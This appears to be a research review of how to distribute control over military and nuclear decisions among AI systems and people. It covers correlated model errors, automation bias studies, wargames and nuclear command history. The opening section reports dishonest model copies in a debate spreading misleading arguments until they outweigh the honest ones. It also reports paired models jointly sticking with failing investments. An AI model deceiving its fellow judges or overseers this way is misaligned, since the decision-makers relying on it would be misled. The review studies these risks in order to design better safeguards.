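| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

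The debate was a little more accurate than one copy alone when nine copies were honest, and a little less accurate when five were. When only one was honest, the debate did worse than a coin flip, because misleading arguments spread faster than the honest copy could correct them. Debate is therefore a poor defense against an enemy who can corrupt most of the systems at once, for example through shared software.

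Models can also reach bad decisions together when none of them is trying to mislead. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) studies escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. The term is unrelated to military escalation. OpenAI's model o4-mini played an executive who had invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions and now had to split another $20 million between them. When the division it had already funded had done badly, the model, working alone, gave it an average of only $4.65 million. As an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to keep funding a failing division.

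Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages. When the copies were peers who decided jointly, they kept funding the failing course in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one copy decided and the other only advised.

This test used an investment task, one model, and only 500 two-copy trials. It can't show how two different models would decide whether to continue a failing offensive. A single copy can also fail this way without a partner. In another test, the prompt told one copy that it had championed the failing division for more than two decades and that its career and savings depended on the division. That copy gave the division an average of 69 percent of the money.

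Models can also fail to agree. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had AI models play the jury in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one dissenting juror persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder suspect. The verdict had to be unanimous, and 17 of the 18 AI juries never reached one. Juries of GPT-4o changed about one vote per run, even when prompted to keep an open mind. Juries of Llama 4 Scout changed two votes per run without that instruction and six with it. The prompts gave every juror a personality and usually a starting vote, which may largely explain why jurors rarely changed their votes. Ersoz also ran each condition only three times.

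Some of this stubbornness would be useful to a military that requires unanimous approval of a strike. In 12 of the runs, eleven jurors initially favored conviction, but no jury convicted. The same stubbornness would also block the response to a real attack. Together, the two studies suggest that the roles in the prompt can strongly affect whether models give in or hold out, so a designer can't assume they will do either.

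### Central and decentralized coordination

AI agents can also divide up a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same computing budget. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

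The table shows how much each arrangement amplified errors and how its performance on two sets of tasks compared with a single agent's.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Financial analysis | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | | |
| Centralized | 4.4 | +81% | −50% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | +73% | −39% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | +75% | −42% |
| Independent | 17.2 | +57% | −70% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how many times more wrong answers independent agents gave. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The independent teams also took no vote, so their poor results are little evidence of how independent judges would perform if someone compared their answers.

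The results depended more on the kind of task than on the kind of team. Every team did better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, but worse at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Across all six sets of tasks, the average difference between teams and a single agent was close to zero. Assessing a missile warning may be more like the financial task, since one system can examine satellite data while another examines radar. Directing an operation step by step is more like the planning task.

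These results somewhat support central checking, because the lead agent can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer. But if no one checks the lead agent, it is a single point of failure in a design that appears to be distributed.

### Which differences between systems matter

Buying from a second supplier is the easiest way to make systems differ, but it reduces shared errors only a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on the other leaderboard, than models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Models from three suppliers also behaved alike in Payne's nuclear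 wargames, where none of them made a concession.

Ghanem suggests that this happens because suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, and some build on a common base model, though they may use different methods for the later stages of training. So training data should matter more than which company supplied the model, although none of these studies isolated its effect. A defense ministry might get more useful differences between models by training one system on its own radar recordings than by buying a third commercial chatbot.

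A military could also choose models by comparing their behavior. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure the models' texts shared by measuring how well one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. Models whose texts shared less structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, and slightly more right ones. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not bring the same benefit. The gain is modest, but a buyer could find such a group using only the models' answers, without the suppliers' help.

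Giving copies different roles is easier still, because it only requires changing the prompt. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as skeptic and subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, a large improvement, with no loss of accuracy. But a badly chosen role can do harm, since the peers in Barkett and colleagues' study also differed from the decider and adviser only in their assigned roles. Asking a copy to look for evidence against an attack seems safer than asking two copies to agree on a response.

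Researchers have done the least testing on differences in the information that systems see, which may matter most. In the tests of voting, every system read the same question or specification. Some failures of the AI-written interceptor programs came from ambiguous wording in that specification, so a better model might not have prevented them. Even a copy of the same model could expose a satellite fault if it read only radar, but it would share the original's errors of judgment.

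Ghanem recommends conventional software instead of another language model for the second check wherever someone can write down an exact rule, because such software doesn't learn the same habits from the same text. The program could reject any target on a list of hospitals, but it would not reject a hospital missing from the list.

Few of these tests are military. The interceptor programs come closest, but they solve a geometry problem with a known answer. The other tests mostly involve quizzes, code, law, investment and office work. A military would have to measure how its own systems fail together, and Ghanem proposes a way to do this. When one system checks another, testers count how often the checking system misses the other system's own mistakes and how often it misses mistakes that the testers planted independently. If it misses 30 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second,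 it is three times as likely to miss the other system's mistakes as planted ones. Testers would have to repeat this for every pair of systems and after every update.

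## Experiments with people who decide alongside AI

A military could also have a person check an AI system. A person has learned from different experience, so they might catch a mistake that several language models share, but only if they judge the case independently. Researchers have tested how well people do this after seeing a machine's answer, usually with one person and one system.

### How a person stops being a second judge

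Automation bias can build up in steps. The machine first narrows the choice, so an officer who receives three ways to strike an airfield may never consider a fourth, or waiting. The officer then checks less, because the machine has been right before or because there is little time. When the evidence is unclear, the officer accepts the machine's answer. After these steps, the officer's approval adds very little information.

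In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two kinds of mistake that come from relying too much on a machine: acting on its wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because it raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say this happened in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

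Even a slight tendency to defer to an AI system makes an officer's second approval less effective. Suppose the system and the officer each accept 5 percent of false warnings, and both must approve before the military responds. If they judge independently, the military responds to 0.25 percent of false warnings. If the officer instead reverses a correct rejection one time in ten after seeing that the system accepted the warning, the officer approves 14.5 percent of the false warnings the system accepts. The military then responds to about 0.7 percent of all false warnings, nearly three times as many. If the officer defers half the time, the military responds to 2.6 percent, and the officer blocks only about half of the false warnings the system accepts.

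### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how often people change their answers after seeing advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

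Respondents changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from AI, the people least familiar with it switched 19 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 29 percent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. If so, a short introductory course could make officers more trusting without making them more careful. But people who know more about AI may differ in other ways, so the survey can't show what a course would do.

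Switching can be reasonable. Respondents got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But they paid little attention to how good the advice was likely to be. Describing the AI system as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than 2 percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey in 2022. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished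 between them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, and they took the survey three years later, when the public had more experience with AI. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background. The study tested future lieutenants identifying airplanes, which is very different from generals deciding whether to retaliate.

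The study's finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials is doubtful. If accurate, it would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and they report 516 of these for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The 45 percent therefore probably includes many trials in which people were right, saw that the AI agreed, and kept their answer.

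The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may also depend on how often the machine is wrong. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, an error rate no military would accept in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. Officers using a highly accurate system might therefore check its advice less well than the cadets did.

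### When the pair is worse than the machine

A person who sometimes follows bad advice may still improve the result overall. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

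Two tasks from one of these experiments show why the average can obscure large variation in the results. Both tasks used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI system.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, pairs of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

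Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a review that AI agents keep up to date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI in its October 2026 edition, in *AutoAnalysis*, and find the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, those differences would be 5.3 and 3.5 points. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included a score for the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

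These results support Hill and Gerras's view that a person may add nothing to a machine that is already better at the task. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes an example from the US Navy. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy has launched aircraft this way many times and knows how often the computer fails, whereas no government has such a record for decisions to start a war.

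Average accuracy also counts a false alarm and a missed response as equally bad. Suppose the AI system and the person in the hotel review task make independent errors, each misjudges honest and fake reviews at the same rate, and the website deletes a review only if both call it fake. The share of honest reviews deleted falls from 27 percent with the AI alone to 12 percent, while the share of fakes missed rises from 27 to 60 percent. A government deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons could reasonably accept such a trade, although it would be a poor one for policing hotel reviews. The experiments mostly measured the effects of advice, so they provide little evidence about a person who can only refuse.

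Dividing a task between a person and an AI may help more than having both answer the same question. An AI system might track the objects on radar, for instance, while an officer considers why the rival would attack now. In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work had better results than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

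### Battle plans in seconds

Since 2025, the US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own staff in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. However, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a general on the project said the AI drew up attack plans about 400 times faster than the staff did, but not all of the plans would work.

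The third trial, in September 2025, set problems such as planning an airstrike and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Six companies supplied AI tools, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The planners took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48 percent of these viable. According to Nellis Air Force Base, the tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

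In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge gave several reasons not to read the experiment as a fair contest. The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the planners under stress. One planner was an airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the best tools retained but people forgot under pressure. However, the company behind the winning tool had already reformatted all of that material for its software. None of the six tools was ready for real use, and drafting plans is only one of 13 steps toward an order that units can carry out.

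These figures compare machines with people, so they don't show how well an officer would catch a machine's bad plans. Catching them would probably be hard, because 300 solutions per problem would leave an officer with the kind of backlog that Hill and Gerras describe. In practice the officer will look at the few plans that the software ranks highest, so much of the decision will depend on the ranking. One participant praised the AI because "it gave us a solid starting point to build from." Starting from the AI's plan saves time, but it can also make people less likely to consider other ideas.

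### A team that trusted the plan

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. Officers on a staff course could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers at first discouraged them from using it because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they had permission, the officers asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources they didn't have. They noticed this about 30 minutes into play, but one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

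Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees even after having reason to drop it. The officers found the flaw themselves, so the problem was more a reluctance to act on it than a failure to check.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists worked on a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so people don't always follow the AI. But neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission, so neither corrected the other. Wilcox and Metcalf blame a basic limit of generative AI, which they say can't reason about unprecedented situations. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing prompted the model to consider it.

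Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They describe two exercises with one model from 2024 and no comparison team without AI.

Groups can go wrong in further ways. In groupthink, members keep their doubts to themselves because everyone else seems to agree, and a machine's recommendation can start this before anyone has spoken. Responsibility also becomes easier to avoid. In what Sagan calls social shirking, people neglect checks because they expect a colleague to do them, and an AI system looks like a colleague who never gets tired. If a strike goes wrong, each officer can say that the system recommended it and the others approved.

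Sometimes the organization is at fault when officers trust AI too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who then follows bad advice is obeying the rules, so training officers to be skeptical would not fix the problem. They propose testing this organizational effect with teams in a laboratory. Neither the aircraft surveys nor the War College games had several people working with several different AI systems, as a fully distributed design would require.

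### Judging before, after or against the machine

The aircraft experiments and the War College game differed in when people saw the machine's answer. The cadets committed to an answer first and rarely abandoned a correct one. The War College officers asked for the machine's plan before they had settled on their own, and the plan held them back. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted wrong recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, far more often than in the aircraft experiments, but they don't describe the tasks. These results fit the advice to judge first but don't prove it, because the tasks and the people also differed. A proper test would give two groups the same task and show only one group the machine's answer at the start.

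Making a judgment before consulting the AI is practical only for some decisions. Writing down whether a warning looks real takes seconds, so officials could do it even with ten minutes to decide. The Air Force's planners took 19 minutes to draft a rival battle plan, and spending that long first would remove most of the reason for using the AI. A commander short of time could at least write down the goal, the resources and the main risks before opening the software. If the War College team had done this, it might have seen sooner that its plan didn't fit its resources.

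Another precaution is to have one person argue against the machine. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a general form of this after the official inquiry into the Iraq War criticized groupthink. Its 2018 handbook recommends red teams, which are independent groups that challenge a plan. Neither the surveys nor the wargames gave anyone this role, so they can't show how well it works with AI. Begin and colleagues did find that telling copies of a language model to act as skeptics and experts made their errors less alike. A human skeptic would also need separate information, since someone who reads only the machine's summary can question its reasoning but not its facts. Colleagues may also discount the skeptic's objections because raising them is the skeptic's job.

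All these precautions assume that officers still have judgment of their own. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop it by deciding for themselves, so a generation that mostly approves recommendations may never acquire it. They want academies to make students explain their decisions in writing, and commands to keep the ability to work without AI. Experiments that last minutes or hours can't test whether this loss will happen, but the possibility matters for any design that relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes 20 years from now.

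### How an opponent reacts to an automated threat

Automation also changes what an opponent expects. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automated nuclear threats are more believable, using two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament (MPs).

All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In other versions, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Either he decides whether to launch, or an AI system launches automatically when sensors detect a NATO attack.

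In the first public sample of 800 people, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. The share who strongly opposed defying him was also higher with the automated threat, at 20 percent rather than 11. The 1,060 or so people in the second sample read a version that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. They still found the automated threat more believable, but they weren't clearly less willing to defy it.

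The MPs reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or the machine would decide, but their support for defying him was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought a threat from a machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

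These results are mostly bad news for crisis stability, because even a slight advantage gives governments a reason to automate their threats. Members of the public in the first sample also rated the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher with the automated system, although the MPs saw no clear difference. Fear of an accident may push a target to give in, but it could also lead the target to destroy the system first. Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask about striking first, so that danger remains speculative.

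The benefit to the side making the threat may be smaller than the surveys suggest. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this, because a rival can't see whether the software needs human approval to act. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind also made respondents more supportive of military spending than the vague warning did, so a state that wins one crisis this way may face a better-armed opponent in the next.

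### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries on how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from satellite image analysis to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The fully autonomous weapon had the least support in every country, and people preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones. But on a scale from 1 to 7, average support for the autonomous weapon fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon, so support might have been lower for one that attacks.

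People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to support its military use, and this expectation mattered more than their views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a whole, though it reduced support for the autonomous weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues asked whether a person is involved, but not how many people or AI systems should have to agree. Their results show that the public prefers human control over lethal force, but not whether people would prefer three key-holders to one. A government could satisfy the preference for human control with a single officer who approves whatever the machine proposes.

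Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their own military to lack it when a rival has it. If so, growing public worry about AI won't necessarily keep governments from automating their forces.

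## The record of nuclear command

Governments have been working out who should control nuclear weapons since 1945, whereas experiments with officers and AI last minutes or hours. Nuclear command is therefore the longest-running comparison of concentrated and shared control over overwhelming force. The United States uses both, since one person may order a launch but carrying it out requires more than one.

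### One president, many keys

Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that President Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima, which army leaders drafted and the secretary of war approved. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to use a third bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman later said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for the same rule, because one person can answer a surprise attack faster than a committee.

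To order a launch today, a president proves his or her identity to a command center with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit." The center then turns the order into a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, launch time and codes, and can send it within about a minute. From then on, the two-person rule requires at least two people to act together at each step.

Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish two kinds of code in *The Finger on the Button*. Authenticating codes show that a launch order came from someone entitled to give it. A missile crew compares them with a sealed card, called an authenticator, that it keeps in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. Enabling codes physically unlock the missiles and warheads. The coded lock on a warhead, called a permissive action link, keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. Submarines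 were the last part of the American nuclear force to get a lock that needs a code from outside the vessel, in about 1997. Until then, a submarine's crew could have launched its missiles without an outside code.

In a missile launch center, two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Together they cast one vote to launch. Five such crews share each squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough, so both officers in a crew must agree but only two of the five crews must. Four officers could block a launch by refusing if each belonged to a different crew, but six officers from just three crews could not. If every officer independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing a valid order, the launch would still go ahead more than 99 percent of the time. Lewis and Tertrais add that in some circumstances a single crew can launch all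 50 missiles.

This arrangement divides control among subordinates but concentrates it in one person at the top. It stops a rogue officer from starting a launch and a few reluctant officers from preventing one. Torges wants to adopt several of these safeguards for military AI, but most of them, including the keys and codes, establish only that an order is genuine, not that it is wise.

### Harold Hering's question

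In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training in California to join a Minuteman missile crew. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president." The Air Force removed him from the course and moved to discharge him. When he appealed, the Air Force argued that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. A board of inquiry ruled against him in 1975. Accounts differ on whether he would have obeyed. General Russell Dougherty said that Hering had put his own conditions on turning the key. Hering said that he had always been willing to follow orders. He said he had assumed that some check on the president existed and wanted to know what it was.

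The Air Force had a reasonable concern about launch officers judging the president's order. An officer in an underground launch center can't see the warning data and doesn't know why the president gave the order, so the officer's judgment would be close to a guess. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, accepts this but asks who should judge the order instead.

Senior officials have improvised checks on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Knight-Boyle points out that their subordinates had no duty to comply with either request, and that the two men might have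 had no way to stop a launch.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, which gives some protection. But in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the Congressional Research Service says doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2017 hearing on nuclear launch authority was the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Wellerstein did not find the testimony very reassuring, because the military seemed to have no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted despite objections.

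Legality is also a weaker test in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike expected to kill 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans. Weaver worries more about a president who acts erratically during a war than about one who suddenly orders a nuclear strike in peacetime.

### Requiring more signatures

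In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017) propose a formal check on presidential orders to use nuclear weapons first. Before the United States could carry out such an order, the defense secretary would have to certify that it came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. Betts and Waxman returned to launch reform in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The President and the Bomb* (2018). They argue that certification would help presidents as well as limit them. Officers would have firm legal grounds for refusing an uncertified order and less reason to doubt a certified one, and a hacker would find it harder to insert a false order.

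The main objections to requiring added approval for a launch concern speed and deterrence. Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) argues that any added approval takes time, and that rivals who doubt America's readiness may try to exploit the delay or strike first. She would prefer that the approving officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime. Betts and Waxman answer that the approval rule wouldn't apply during an enemy attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) likewise says that most situations leave time for several people to decide.

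That largely answers the objection about speed, although Knight-Boyle notes that officials could lose time arguing over whether an attack was under way. The objection about deterrence is harder to dismiss when the United States threatens to use nuclear weapons first to defend an ally, because a rival might hope that the attorney general would refuse.

A more general defense of the current system, *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), says the system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. But no president in that time is known to have ordered a launch, so this history can't show how the system would handle a bad order.

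Betts and Waxman's proposal has two other weaknesses. First, the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. In October 1973, Nixon lost his attorney general and the deputy before a third official agreed to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Second, the proposal would help against a rash first strike, but its exemption for enemy attacks means that a false warning, such as one from a faulty satellite, would remove the need for signatures. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, compares a president facing such a warning to the conductor of a runaway train.

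Wellerstein describes another plan, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, that avoids the first weakness. Two other people would have to agree to the order, normally the vice president and the House speaker, because they are next in line for the presidency. The president can't dismiss either of them. If they couldn't be reached in a reasonable time, the president could decide alone, so an enemy would gain little by killing one of them to paralyze the system.

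### States that share the decision

Many countries give a defense minister or a senior general an important role in authorizing nuclear use, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The table shows four arrangements, drawn from accounts by Wellerstein and by Lewis and Tertrais.

| Country | Who must take part at the top | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Advisers have no veto |
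| France | The president and a senior military aide, each with half of the codes | It is unclear whether the aide could start the process |
| Russia | Two or three of the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff | Sources disagree on the rule |
| China | The heads of two committees | One person held both posts in 2019 |

Russia's president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a communications briefcase called a Cheget, although it is less certain that the chief has one. Wellerstein believes that two of the three can authorize a launch, but he doesn't know whether one of them has to be the president. Lewis and Tertrais report that the three prepare the authorization together, and think that a launch may be impossible without the minister or the chief. Any one of the three could therefore block a launch under Lewis and Tertrais's account,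 but not under Wellerstein's.

Even a strict rule might not make the three independent, because the other two owe their jobs to the president. The General Staff also holds the launch codes, so the generals may be able to launch without authorization. Real power can also lie outside the formal arrangement. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, could have ordered a launch without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then prime minister.

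### What Perimetr checks

Whether one person or three must approve a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing them first. The Soviet Union's answer was Perimetr, which entered service in 1985. People often describe it as a machine that launches missiles by itself. Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, described a sequence with people at both ends:

1. In a crisis, a senior leader switches the system on. It is mostly dormant the rest of the time.
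2. The system checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects explosions, it checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive.
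4. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers decide whether to launch special rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles as they fly across the country.

The accounts conflict on the last two steps. In 1992 a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, Varfolomey Korobushin, said the system would launch all the missiles automatically once its sensors were triggered. The same year another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Lewis and Tertrais side with those who think the fully automatic version never entered service. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimetr was still operating, but outsiders cannot check how much of the work people still do.

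Yarynich argued that Perimetr made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could turn it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. Perimetr acts only after explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a launch, while the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed might act on signs of an incoming attack. Perimetr could do little to deter the United States because the Soviet government kept it secret, so its main benefit was to take pressure off Soviet leaders.

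The system still leaves an enormous decision to a few officers with no superior to consult. Their only evidence may be that sensors detected explosions and the telephones stopped working.

### Authority given in advance

The United States dealt with the possible loss of its president through pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. In 1956 President Eisenhower let air-defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had also authorized some commanders to respond to a major attack if they couldn't reach him or had no time to try. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

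Another set of standing orders, called Furtherance, was even riskier. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, it called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. In 1968, all of President Johnson's advisers at a meeting on these orders recommended changing them, and he did. The last known American pre-delegation ended in 1992. It had let the head of North American air defense use small nuclear weapons over American or Canadian territory under strict conditions.

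Under pre-delegation, only one person can authorize a launch until communication fails, after which any of several commanders can. This reduces missed responses but increases false alarms, as Sah and Stiglitz's models predict for a rule that lets any one of several parties act. A broken radio link adds to the risk of false alarms because commanders can mistake it for the president's death.

Better warning systems and communications later reduced the need for it. The United States now relies more on airborne command posts and a line of succession. In Britain, each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every nuclear-armed submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

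### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command center near Moscow that received the satellite data, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

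Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and imperfect. The operators watching the satellite images couldn't see any missiles, but they were using the same satellites, so they weren't an independent check.

Two independent sources of warning were unavailable. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, which would take several more minutes. The Soviet Union also did not yet have working warning satellites in a different kind of orbit, from which the reflections would have looked different.

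Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the computer lacked. Suppose an officer first thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the alarm is real. If only 2 percent of real attacks would start with just a few missiles, but half of false alarms would show just a few, then seeing a few missiles lowers the chance of a real attack to about 4 percent. A programmer could have written this reasoning into the software, but would have had to think of it beforehand. The reasoning could also have been wrong, since a country might open a war with a few missiles aimed at the other side's leaders.

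Luck mattered too. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. He had trained as an engineer, and he believed, though nobody can test this, that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack.

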